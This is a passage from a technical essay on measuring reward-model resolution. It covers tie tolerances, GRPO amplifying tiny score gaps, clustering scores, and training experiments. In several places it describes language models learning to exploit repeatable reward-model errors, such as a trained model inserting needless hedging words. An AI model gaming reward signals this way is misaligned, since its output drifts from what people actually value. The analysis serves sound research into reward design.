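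Deutsch and colleagues illustrate the accuracy measure with six translations. Their human scores are 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2, and a metric scores them 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. There are 15 pairs, of which six are true ties. If we count a gap of exactly ε as a tie, the results are as follows:

| ε | Correct ties | Correct rankings | False ties | False differentiations | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
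| 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 6 | 9/15 |
| 1 | 3 | 7 | 2 | 3 | 10/15 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 10/15 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 9/15 |

At ε = 5, every pair is a tie and the accuracy falls to 6/15.

### Why the best tolerance doesn't measure resolution

The metric in this example orders all nine unequal pairs correctly, including the five that differ by only one point, so it shows no failure of resolution on these six translations. But tie calibration still sets a tolerance of 1 or 2, because the metric gives some equal translations different scores.

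The best tolerance also depends on what each error costs. Let a false tie cost 1 and a false differentiation cost k. The total costs for the four tolerances are then 6k, 2 + 3k, 4 + k and 6, so the cheapest choice changes with k:

- below 2/3, ε = 0;
- from 2/3 to 1, ε = 1;
- from 1 to 2, ε = 2;
- above 2, ε = 3.

For the same scores, every tolerance in the table is the best one for some value of k. Changing the number of true ties has the same effect as changing the weight given to errors on them. If a test set contained twice as many tied pairs with the same mix of score gaps, the number of false differentiations at each tolerance would double, and the most accurate tolerance would be 2 or 3.

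A noisy reward model behaves in the same way. Suppose a share q of pairs are true ties and the rest differ by exactly 2 rating points. The score gap equals the utility difference plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. To maximise accuracy, we should call a pair a tie whenever the responses are more likely to be equal than the higher-scored one is to be better. At a score gap of g, the ratio of these two probabilities is

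$$\frac{P(\text{higher-scored response is better})}{P(\text{equal})} = \frac{1-q}{2q}\,e^{2g-2}$$

Setting the ratio to 1 gives the best tolerance:

$$\varepsilon = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{2q}{1-q}$$

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. If a false differentiation costs k times as much as a false tie, the fraction inside the logarithm is multiplied by k.

| True ties | Best ε, all errors cost the same | Best ε, false differentiations cost five times as much |
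|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0.68 |
| 20% | 0.65 | 1.46 |
| 33% | 1.00 | 1.80 |
| 50% | 1.35 | 2.15 |
| 80% | 2.04 | 2.84 |

The reward model is the same in every row, with a JND of 0.67 points. Penalizing false rankings five times as heavily would barely change ε in this example. With a third of pairs tied, ε would rise only from 1.00 to 1.03, because the higher-scored response is worse in under 1% of pairs with a gap of 1.

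### What a tie is for

Someone who only wants the better of two responses should usually set ε to zero. Breaking a tie with a coin toss picks the better response half the time. Choosing the higher-scoring response works slightly better, even when the score gap is tiny, as long as the reward model is more accurate than chance at that gap. A nonzero ε is useful when there is a better way to handle ties than a coin toss, such as choosing the cheaper response or asking a person.

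The size of the possible loss matters as well as its probability. Suppose the utility differences in a pool are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 2, and the noise in the score gap has a standard deviation of 1. If we always choose the higher-scored response, we lose an average of 0.36 points at a gap of 0, 0.09 at a gap of 1 and 0.01 at a gap of 2. If a person can always identify the better response and we value their time at 0.1 points, asking them is worthwhile whenever the gap is below 0.94. If we value their time at only 0.02 points, asking them is worthwhile up to a gap of 1.8.

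The best ε also depends on how the tester defines a true tie. On a continuous utility scale, two responses almost never have exactly the same quality, so the tester has to decide how small a difference is too small to matter. ITU counts a pair as tied when the difference is not statistically significant, which is a poor choice here because it depends on the number of raters. A larger panel finds more significant differences, which leaves fewer ties and lowers the best ε. A fixed margin, such as a quarter of a rating point, avoids this problem, but the ratings must be precise enough to tell which pairs fall within it.

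### Stability between data sets

A tolerance is only useful if it still works on new responses. Deutsch and colleagues tested this with BLEURT-20, an automatic translation metric, on data from 2021 and 2022. For English-German, the best ε differed by 0.03 between the two years, and using one year's ε on the other year's data changed accuracy by about 2% in relative terms. For Chinese-English, the tolerances didn't transfer. Calling a pair a tie almost never helped in the 2021 data but often did in 2022. They suspect this was because the share of true ties rose from 23% to 41%.

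Their other results fit this explanation. In 2022, 53% of English-German pairs were tied, compared with 44% of English-Russian pairs. Of the 16 automatic metrics with results for both languages, 12 had a smaller best ε for English-Russian and four had the same best ε for both. For the metric MS-COMET-22, the best ε was 4.65 for English-German and 2.47 for English-Russian. The two language pairs differ in other ways, so the share of ties may not be the only cause.

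Deutsch and colleagues accept this instability because they use ε only to compare metrics, and they calibrate it on the same data they compare them on. A user who has to set ε in advance can't do this. For reward models, the share of ties could easily change between testing and use. A test set might pair responses from strong and weak language models, while in practice the reward model compares several responses from one model, many of them about equally good. The best ε would then be larger in use than in testing. If the tester knows the new share of ties, they can reweight the tied and untied pairs in the test set to match it and choose ε again, provided that the score gaps within each group stay similar.

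Calibration can also hide a bad metric. The metric REUSE ranked translations in the wrong order slightly more often than in the right one, and its accuracy without a tolerance was 31.9%. With the best tolerance, its accuracy rose to 53.4%, the same as the dummy metric's. All the real metrics scored between 53.4% and 60.5% after calibration, so most of their accuracy could have come from the frequency of ties. A report on a reward model should therefore also include its accuracy on unequal pairs.

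### Later criticism

Two years later, Dilanni and Deutsch (2025) objected in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* that this accuracy measure ignores the size of the difference between two translations. A metric loses as much credit for misjudging a pair that differs by one minor error as for misjudging a pair with one good translation and one useless one.

One test of tie-calibrated accuracy used a deliberately limited metric that is given only the translation, not the original text, so it can detect clumsy writing but should miss most errors of meaning. On English-German data from 2024, tie-calibrated accuracy ranked this metric 6th of 26. On the 2023 data, it ranked two new rounds of human scores 5th and 8th, behind several automatic metrics.

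Their alternative, Pairwise Difference Pearson, measures how closely the metric's score differences between translations of the same sentence correlate with the human score differences, across all sentences. It ranked the limited metric 16th and the two rounds of human scores 1st and 2nd. The researchers assume that human scores should rank highest, which is plausible but not certain. The new measure is also more sensitive to a single extreme score.

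To see why the rankings differed, Dilanni and Deutsch built an ideal detector for each type of translation error. Under tie-calibrated accuracy, a detector's score correlated more strongly with how common its type of error was (a rank correlation of 0.66) than with how serious that error was (0.30). Under the new measure, the correlation was stronger for seriousness (0.74) than for frequency (0.40). Someone choosing between reward models might prefer the new measure because it would penalise a model like Even for its mistakes on pairs that are three points apart. But it doesn't provide a tie tolerance, so a tester could keep the search for ε and replace accuracy with the average utility lost, as in the example of asking a person.

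Up to 2024, the shared task on translation metrics at WMT, an annual machine translation conference, used tie-calibrated accuracy as one of its measures. In 2025, WMT merged this task with one on estimating translation quality. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports that large language models did well at comparing whole translation systems, but baseline metrics that use a human reference translation did better on individual translations. Averaging scores over many texts cancels some of the errors that affect a comparison of two individual translations, so success with whole systems doesn't justify a small tolerance for single pairs.

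### Can one tolerance serve every prompt?

*Ambiguity of Objective Image Quality Metrics* (Cheon, Vigier and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which a single tolerance fails. Fifteen people compared two versions of a picture of parrots whose PSNR scores differed by 2.49 decibels, and 14 preferred the higher-scored version. Two versions of a picture of a house differed by slightly more, 2.54 decibels, but six of the 15 people preferred the lower-scored version. A tolerance small enough to count the two parrot pictures as different would also count the two house pictures as different.

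To measure such effects, Cheon and colleagues calculated ambiguity intervals, the ranges of a metric's scores within which people can't see a difference. They made 100 versions of each image with steadily increasing distortion. For each version, they used a model of human vision to find how far the distortion could rise or fall before a viewer would notice. The metric's scores at these two points are the ends of the interval.

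The interval widths depended on the image, its quality and the type of distortion. Averaged over 33 metrics, they were 0.03% of the metric's range for random noise, 0.3% for JPEG compression, 3% for JPEG2000 compression and 11% for blur. Intervals generally widened as the assumed viewing distance increased. The most accurate metric didn't always have the narrowest intervals.

These intervals don't reflect all of a metric's errors. Each one is based on versions of a single image with more or less of the same distortion, so a metric that consistently penalizes blur too little compared with noise could still have narrow intervals. The results also rely on a model of vision instead of new ratings from people.

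We could choose a reward model's tolerance, the largest score gap that counts as a tie, by collecting pairs of responses that a panel considers equally good and measuring their score gaps separately for each kind of prompt. If 95% of the gaps were below 0.4 for summaries and 95% were below 2.5 for programs, a single tolerance would be too large for summaries or too small for programs. Equal pairs show only how often a tolerance mistakes equally good responses for different ones, so we would also need unequal pairs to measure how many real differences it treats as ties.

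One reason to expect such variation is that the sensitivity s, the number of score points per point of utility, may differ between tasks. If s is 2 for summaries and 0.5 for programs, a tolerance of 1 score point hides utility differences of up to half a point in summaries and up to 2 points in programs, even without noise. The noise and the share of true ties may also vary between prompts.

Two simple corrections don't solve this. The first uses relative gaps, so that a difference of 0.1 counts for more between low scores than between high ones. Deutsch and colleagues tried this for translation and found little difference. Relative gaps make no sense for a reward model, because adding a constant to both scores would change the relative gap without changing the responses. The second divides each gap by the standard deviation of the scores for that prompt. Responses that score 1.0, 1.1 and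 1.2 would then look as far apart as responses that score 1, 3 and 5, even if the first three are equally good.

The right tolerance may even vary within a prompt. ITU allows for this by fixing the threshold on the viewers' quality scale and converting it back to the metric's scores. Suppose quality runs from 0 to 1 and follows a logistic curve of the score, and the threshold is 0.1 on the quality scale. To improve quality by 0.1, the score must rise by 0.41 from 0, in the middle of the curve, but by 1.93 from 2, where the curve flattens. The verdicts still form a semiorder because the threshold is fixed on the quality scale. Fitting this curve for a reward model would take many rated responses to each prompt, since the arbitrary constant shifts the curve from one prompt to the next.

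When human raters give two translations the same score, both are usually error-free, and the tolerance for Metric-X on Chinese-English mainly produced ties between high-scoring translations. Deutsch and colleagues suggest first finding a score above which a translation counts as perfect, then calibrating a tolerance for the rest. A reward model could not use one cut-off for all prompts, because the arbitrary constant in its scores can differ between prompts.

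A more practical option is a separate tolerance for each broad kind of prompt, such as summaries, programs and general conversation. Each tolerance needs its own labeled pairs, and if there are only a few, the chosen value may fit them by chance. A tester can choose the tolerances on one set of prompts, then compare them with a single shared tolerance on another set, using the same error penalties. If the separate tolerances don't reduce the total penalty on the new prompts, the shared one is the safer choice.

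## What happens in training when equal responses get unequal scores

Reinforcement learning usually makes the higher-scoring of two responses more likely, even when the gap is so small that a person choosing between them could treat it as a tie, and repeats this over thousands of updates. If two kinds of response are equally good but one always scores slightly higher, training can produce a language model that writes only the higher-scoring kind.

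### How training enlarges a small gap

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a widely used training algorithm. The language model writes a group of responses to each prompt, often eight, and the reward model scores them. GRPO converts each score $r_i$ into an advantage by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training then makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. Subtracting the mean removes the prompt's arbitrary constant. Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the size of the gaps:

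| Scores | Advantages |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| 1.00, 1.01, 1.02, 1.03 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |

Groups with a gap of 0.01 change the language model as strongly as groups with a gap of 1, even if the smaller gaps are only errors and the larger ones reflect real differences. With two responses per group, the advantages are always 1 and −1, so they depend only on the sign of the gap, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) compares GRPO with variants that treat the standard deviation differently, including Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by it.

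Without the division, small gaps have less effect but still add up. Suppose there are two equally good ways to answer a prompt, and the reward model always scores the first higher by g. Let p be the share of responses that use the first way. In a large group, the standard deviation of the scores is $g\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The average update to the log odds of the first way is then proportional to

$$p(1-p)\,g \quad \text{without the division, and} \quad \sqrt{p(1-p)} \quad \text{with it.}$$

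The second expression doesn't contain g. With a step size of 0.1, we can calculate how many updates it takes to raise p from 50% to 90%:

| Score gap | Without the division | With the division |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 133 | 53 |
| 0.01 | 13,300 | 53 |

Without the division, the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model limits the effect of a small gap. With a penalty strength of 0.05, a gap of 0.01 can raise p from 50% to only 55%. With the division, the same penalty has little effect, and p keeps rising towards 100% unless the penalty strength is at least 1.5.

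### When errors supply most of the signal

In practice, the scores in a group differ because of both real differences and errors. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) models a score as true utility f plus noise with variance τ². If the two are independent, the share of the variation in advantages that comes from noise is

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\text{Var}(f) + \tau^2}$$

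Suppose τ² is 1. Early in training, when the responses vary widely in quality, Var(f) might be 4, and noise would account for 20% of the variation. Once the language model answers almost equally well every time, Var(f) might fall to 0.1, and noise would account for 91%. The division keeps the advantages the same size throughout, so the reward model's errors have more influence as the real differences shrink.

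*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* reports that removing the division improved results when the rewards were continuous and noisy, but made little difference for math problems with exact right-or-wrong rewards. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, with the noise held constant, the lower bound on an update's random variation is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards. A prompt with a hundredth of the reward variance therefore has a bound 100 times as high.

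Noise can also reverse the direction of an update. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) derives how much noise remains after subtracting the group mean. If each score has independent normal noise with standard deviation σ, and the group has G responses, a response that is better than the group average by Δ gets a positive advantage with probability

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sigma\sqrt{1-1/G}}\right)$$

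If a reward model has a noise of 1 rating point, its JND is 0.95. With this reward model, a response that is half a point better than average in a group of eight gets a negative advantage 30% of the time. Much of the effect of random noise cancels out over many updates, but the language model can learn to exploit repeatable errors.

Rewards with only two values limit how much dividing by the standard deviation can amplify. In a group of eight right-or-wrong rewards, the standard deviation is between 0.33 and 0.5 unless all the rewards are equal, in which case there is no update. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) contrasts this with a recommender system whose reward is the share of 40 people who named an item. If only one list in a group contains a named item, that list gets the same advantage whether one person named the item or all 40 did, so the division amplifies a single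 vote 40-fold. One training run on these averaged rewards diverged without a control on length. With the control, another language model learned about as well from them as from two-valued rewards, so the 40-fold amplification is a worst case.

### Discriminative ability and specificity

Viswanathan and colleagues, who gave the Wimbledon example, argue that benchmarks miss this problem because they assume that one response is always better. They replace accuracy with two measures, each at a tolerance ε:

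$$D(\varepsilon) = P(r_a > r_b + \varepsilon \mid u_a > u_b)$$

$$\text{Spec}(\varepsilon) = 1 - P(|r_a - r_b| > \varepsilon \mid u_a = u_b)$$

Discriminative ability D is the share of unequal pairs in which the better response wins by more than the tolerance. Specificity is the share of equal pairs whose scores differ by no more than the tolerance, and oversensitivity is the share whose scores differ by more. In the Wimbledon example, with a tolerance of 3 points, Skywork V1 scores the winner more than 3 points above the non-winner in 10 of 12 pairs, so its discriminative ability is 83%, but its specificity is only 25%.

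### What a tolerance can achieve in theory

Viswanathan and colleagues analyse a simple case to see whether a tolerance can solve the problem. Utility takes whole-number values, and each score is a linear function of utility plus an error. If raising utility by one raises the score by *d*, the error is uniformly distributed between −*d*/2 and *d*/2. Scores for different utilities therefore never overlap, so the reward model orders every unequal pair correctly, but it almost never gives equal responses equal scores.

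Measure ε in utility steps. The difference between two of these errors lies between −1 and 1 and has a triangular distribution. For equal responses, it exceeds ε in either direction with probability (1 − ε)². For responses one step apart, the gap is 1 plus this difference, which is at most ε with probability ε²/2. So

$$\text{Spec}(\varepsilon) = \varepsilon(2-\varepsilon) \qquad\qquad D(\varepsilon) = 1 - \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}$$

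| Tolerance in steps | Discriminative ability | Specificity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| 1/3 | 94% | 56% | 75% |
| 2/3 | 78% | 89% | 83% |
| 1 | 50% | 100% | 75% |

The average is ½ + ε − ¾ε², where ε is the tolerance. Its maximum is only 5/6, at ε = 2/3, even though the reward model never misorders a pair.

If there are only two levels of utility, a cut-off can make equal responses always tie. We replace every score below the midpoint between the two levels with 0 and every score above it with 1. The better response then always wins, and both measures are 100%. Converting scores to a few fixed values in this way is called discretization.

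The cut-off does better than the tolerance because it uses the location of the two levels on the score scale. Developers rarely know that location, and it can differ from prompt to prompt. If the cut-off is off by δ steps and the two levels contribute equal numbers of tied pairs, the average falls to 1 − δ + δ²/2. The cut-off then does worse than the best tolerance when δ is more than 0.18.

Viswanathan and colleagues also prove a version for normally distributed noise, in which a midpoint cut-off has a higher average than any tolerance below one step. The advantage depends on how noisy the reward model is:

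| Noise on each score | JND | Midpoint cut-off | Best tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a step | 0.48 steps | 72.0% | 67.7% (ε = 0.85) |
| One step | 0.95 steps | 52.6% | 54.2% (ε = 1.89) |

In the second row, the best tolerance is more than one step, so the proof doesn't cover it, and it beats the cut-off. Discretization therefore works best for reward models whose resolution limit is already much smaller than the steps between utility levels.

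The assumption of whole-number utility is also questionable. Viswanathan and colleagues defend it by noting that people can't perceive differences below a certain size, but this limit doesn't divide responses into separate classes. Luce's coffee drinker, for example, is indifferent between neighbouring cups but not between all of them.

### Grouping scores into clusters

Since the right cut-offs are unknown in practice, Viswanathan and colleagues estimate clusters from the scores in each group of responses. Their algorithm needs no further training of the reward model:

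1. Score every response, then score it four more times with dropout switching off a random 2% of the network. The spread of these scores estimates the noise σ.
2. For each pair, calculate the probability that the true score gap is less than a chosen amount Δ.
3. Merge responses into clusters, starting with the most similar, as long as every pair in a cluster has a probability above a chosen level p*.
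4. Replace each response's score with the rank of its cluster.

If two responses have a measured gap of g, the probability in the second step is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\Delta - g}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2}}\right) - \Phi\left(\frac{-\Delta - g}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2}}\right)$$

For the two Skywork models, Δ is 10 score points and p* is 0.8. If each score has 3 points of noise, two responses can share a cluster when their scores differ by at most 6.4 points.

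This formula makes noisier scores harder to tie, whereas a tolerance based on the resolution limit would grow with the noise. With no noise, two responses could share a cluster if their scores differed by up to 10 points. With noise above 5.5 points, they could not share one even if their scores were identical, because we could not be 80% sure that the true gap is below 10.

The dropout estimates may matter little in practice, since using 3, 4, 8 or 12 dropout passes gave almost identical results for Skywork V1. In that test, specificity after clustering was about 43.5%, compared with 52.5% in the main results and 42.4% for the raw scores, so other details of the set-up evidently matter.

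Clusters also make ties transitive. Suppose three responses score 0, 5 and 11, with a limit of 6.4. The middle response is close enough to tie with either of the others, but the outer two are too far apart to tie. The algorithm merges the closest pair, 0 and 5, and gives the three responses ranks of 1, 1 and 2. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the difference in advantage between the second and third responses is 2.12 with ranks, up from 1.33 with the original scores, although their gap of 6 is within the limit. No other way of assigning rewards would avoid the problem entirely, because if the outer two responses get different rewards, the middle one can equal at most one of them.

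### Equal answers in RewardBench 2

Measuring oversensitivity in real reward models requires responses known to be equally good. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) includes a ties subset with 102 handwritten prompts, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven correct answers. The subset accounts for one sixth of the benchmark's overall score.

The subset has two tests. A reward model passes the first on a prompt if every correct answer outscores every incorrect one. It passes the second if the gap between the lowest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring incorrect answer is larger than the spread among the correct answers. If the correct answers score 5, 6 and 7 and the best incorrect answer scores 4, the model passes the first test but fails the second, because the gap is 1 and the spread is 2. If the best incorrect answer scored −10, the model would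 pass both. A model can therefore pass both tests while giving equally good answers very different scores, as long as the gap between the correct and incorrect answers is even larger.

Viswanathan and colleagues applied their own two measures to these prompts, with a tolerance of 10% of the spread of scores for each prompt. They chose this value because it gave the raw scores their best results in most settings. Clustering raised specificity for all four reward models and lowered discriminative ability:

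| Reward model | Discriminative ability: raw | Discriminative ability: clustered | Specificity: raw | Specificity: clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2% | 97.4% | 42.4% | 52.5% |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1% | 96.0% | 45.2% | 50.4% |
| GRM | 97.0% | 82.6% | 41.4% | 78.5% |
| ArmoRM | 93.3% | 85.4% | 35.4% | 56.0% |

Clustering raised the average of specificity and discriminative ability in every case, but that average gives both kinds of mistake equal weight. GRM gained 37.1 points of specificity and lost 14.4 points of discriminative ability. Clustering therefore makes GRM worse if unequal pairs matter more than 2.6 times as much as equal ones, either because they are more common or because mistakes on them do more harm. The threshold is about the same for Skywork V2 and ArmoRM, and 5.6 for Skywork V1.

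The downside is clearer on the benchmark's first test, where the share of prompts on which every correct answer outscored every incorrect one fell from 83% to 35% for GRM and from 99% to 75% for Skywork V1. A prompt fails this test if even one correct answer is in the same cluster as an incorrect one.

Averaging four scores taken with dropout, without clustering, did not improve specificity for any of the models. We would expect this if most of the score differences between equal answers come from repeatable error.

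The specificity figures also assume that all incorrect answers to a prompt are equally bad. A reward model that scored "pink" above "Tuesday" as a color of the rainbow would lose specificity, though many people would agree with its ranking. The settings Δ and p* came from only 13 handwritten prompts. They differ between reward models, with Δ ranging from 0.08 for ArmoRM to 10 for the Skywork models, so a developer would have to choose new ones for each model.

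### Training on a preference for hedging

Viswanathan and colleagues ran a controlled experiment to test whether training exploits such differences. They built preference data in which most pairs compared a response that followed precise instructions with one that didn't, written in the same style. In the remaining 10% or 20% of pairs, the two responses were equally correct, and the preferred one used hedging words such as "possibly" and "maybe". They trained a Bradley-Terry reward model on each mixture, then used its scores to train language models.

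With raw scores, the language models first got better at following instructions, then worse. With the 20% mixture, they also hedged heavily. By step 32, one model answered a riddle with a guess and a few qualifications. By step 112, it was inserting "possibly" where the word made no sense. With clustered scores, the models hedged less and kept their ability to follow instructions.

This experiment is the best evidence that scoring equally correct responses differently can do harm, because the researchers introduced the difference themselves. It also shows that a cruder correction can fail, since clipping the most extreme 20% of scores worked well with the 10% mixture but badly damaged instruction following with the 20% mixture. However, the labels explicitly rewarded hedging, so the experiment tested a consistent preference that the reward model had learned from its data. It doesn't show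 how much damage the smaller and less consistent errors in ordinary reward models would do.

### Twenty-four training comparisons

Viswanathan and colleagues then used the four existing reward models to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO, in groups of eight responses. They trained with raw and clustered scores at drift penalties of 0.01 and 0.05, and repeated each run with three random seeds. They tested the trained models on GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH (competition mathematics) and IFEval (following precise instructions). With four reward models, two penalties and three benchmarks, this gave 24 comparisons between raw and clustered scores. Clustering added 15% to the running time.

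They count a difference only if it is larger than one standard deviation across the seeds. By this criterion, they report that clustering was better in 10 comparisons, about the same in 14 and worse in none. Some of the results, with the starting model's accuracy for comparison, were:

| Reward model and benchmark | Penalty | Before training | Raw scores | Clustered scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
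| GRM, IFEval | 0.01 | 77.5% | 43.5% | 63.0% |
| GRM, IFEval | 0.05 | 77.5% | 66.1% | 69.1% |
| ArmoRM, IFEval | 0.05 | 77.5% | 60.0% | 80.0% |
| Skywork V1, GSM8K | 0.01 | 77.3% | 77.0% | 84.4% |
| Skywork V1, GSM8K | 0.05 | 77.3% | 86.6% | 86.2% |
| Skywork V2, MATH | 0.01 | 47.2% | 50.1% | 47.8% |

One standard deviation across three seeds is a weak criterion, and the count depends on how we apply it. If we require that the ranges within one standard deviation of the two averages not overlap, eight improvements remain, and in a ninth comparison the ranges just touch. In the last row of the table, the ranges overlap, but the drop of 2.3 points is larger than either standard deviation (1.6 and 1.5). The 24 comparisons are also not independent, because each trained model has a result on all three benchmarks.

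In five of the eight clear improvements, the model trained on clustered scores was still worse than before training, so much of the benefit was a reduction in damage. Anything that slows training could have this effect, including a stronger penalty. For GRM on IFEval, raising the penalty from 0.01 to 0.05 with raw scores helped more than clustering did at 0.01. But slower training doesn't explain all the results, since with ArmoRM, clustering raised IFEval accuracy by 20 points even at the stronger penalty.

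The results fit the proposed mechanism in one respect. GRM and ArmoRM gained the most specificity from clustering and also had most of the clear improvements in training, while Skywork V2 gained the least and had none. Four reward models are too few to establish this relationship, and all the runs used the same starting model and algorithm. The comparison also didn't include GRPO without division by the standard deviation, so it is unclear whether that simpler change would give the same benefit.

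### Whether more variation in rewards is better

Larger score differences can speed up training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that if a reward model gives a language model's responses very similar scores, training raises the reward slowly, however accurate the reward model is. The calculation with two ways of answering shows why. Without the division, a gap of 0.01 takes 100 times as many updates as a gap of 1. This delay is a drawback if the higher-scoring way really is better.

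A more accurate reward model can therefore train a language model less effectively. A reward model can also work well for one language model and not another, because the variation in its scores depends on the responses it scores. Ties have an even stronger effect than small gaps. If clustering puts all eight responses in one cluster, the reward produces no update, even if some are slightly better.

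Viswanathan and colleagues reply that the source of the variation matters more than the amount, because variation between responses of different quality helps training while variation between equally good responses harms it. The two positions are compatible, since a reward model that produces slow learning may have too little of the first kind and an oversensitive one too much of the second. GRPO's division weakens the case for larger gaps, because it makes the speed of learning in the simple example independent of their size. It still matters how much of the variation comes from real differences. Viswanathan and colleagues acknowledge that discretization could slow learning and lower the best performance a model reaches.

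Other results suggest that moderate differences between reward models may not matter much in training. Malik and colleagues trained language models with PPO on 17 reward models. Among reward models that suited the language model being trained, overall RewardBench 2 scores between 49.8% and 68.5% led to similarly good results. Performance dropped when the reward model came from a different line of language models or had learned from different prompts. In best-of-16 selection, by contrast, the overall score correlated strongly with performance (0.87) across 113 reward models. The ties subset predicted performance less well than most other subsets, which the researchers attribute to downstream tests that don't directly measure the skill it tests.

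### Breaking ties in rubric rewards

A rubric is a list of criteria for judging a response. The usual reward adds up the points for the criteria a response meets, so two responses that meet different criteria can tie. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) argues that such ties discard information. Its method estimates how difficult each criterion is and how sharply it separates good responses from bad ones. The reward is then the level of quality that best explains which criteria a response met.

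The method produced 2% to 58% fewer tied pairs than adding up points, depending on the dataset and language model. Qwen3.5-4B met 75.1% of the criteria on average after training with the method, compared with 73.4% after training on added-up points. For two other language models, the results of the two methods were within 0.2 percentage points of each other. Each condition had only one training run, so even the 1.7-point difference for Qwen3.5-4B could be partly due to chance.

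Breaking ties probably wasn't the only source of the gain on Qwen3.5-4B. Yazdani and colleagues also tried simpler versions that estimate difficulty from how often responses meet each criterion. These can also separate responses with equal totals, but they did only about as well as adding up points, so the way the method broke ties seems to have mattered more than the number it broke.

The new distinctions were fairly stable. When the judge assessed the same responses three times, the method kept more pairs separated in the same order than adding up points did, by 5.4 percentage points on average. This is evidence against random noise as the source of the distinctions, but it doesn't rule out repeatable error.

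### How much noise training can tolerate

A coarse resolution limit would matter less if training could tolerate a high rate of wrong rewards. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) tested this with short programming problems in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. Each program's reward was the share of three tests it passed. They deliberately reversed some test results during training, then evaluated the trained models with the correct tests.

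When noise reversed every result in a group at once, Qwen3 8B still performed within 1 percentage point of its result without noise at every tested rate up to 20%, and within about 2 points at 30%. Its performance dropped substantially at 40%. These estimates are imprecise, and at 20% the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

Reversing a whole group flips the sign of each advantage in it. If a share p of groups is reversed, the average advantage is (1 − 2p) times the correct one. If 20% of groups are reversed, the average update therefore still points in the right direction but is 60% of its normal size.

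But this kind of noise never separates equal responses, because two programs that pass the same tests still get the same reward after the reversal. Plesner and colleagues also tested noise that can separate them. The table shows the best validation results at a noise rate of 10%:

| What the noise reverses | Can separate programs that pass the same tests | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | 90.0% | 90.5% |
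| All results for the group | No | 89.1% | 90.0% |
| One test's results for the whole group | No | 89.3% | 89.1% |
| All results for one program | Yes | 86.4% | 86.6% |
| Single results | Yes | 85.4% | 87.5% |

The noise that can give equal programs different scores did more harm with both language models. This fits the argument about oversensitivity, but noise that affects individual programs also ranks worse programs above better ones, so we can't attribute the whole loss to broken ties. Most of the noisy conditions had only one or two runs.

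The reversals were also redrawn each time a problem came up, so they imitate random noise, not repeatable error. Another experiment came closer to repeatable error by having a language model, the judge, predict the test results instead of running the tests. Qwen3 8B went from 48.7% before training to 87.1% with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 70.4% with a 4-billion-parameter judge. Each result comes from a single run, and the smaller judge may simply have made more mistakes, so the experiment can't show how much of the drop came from repeated errors.
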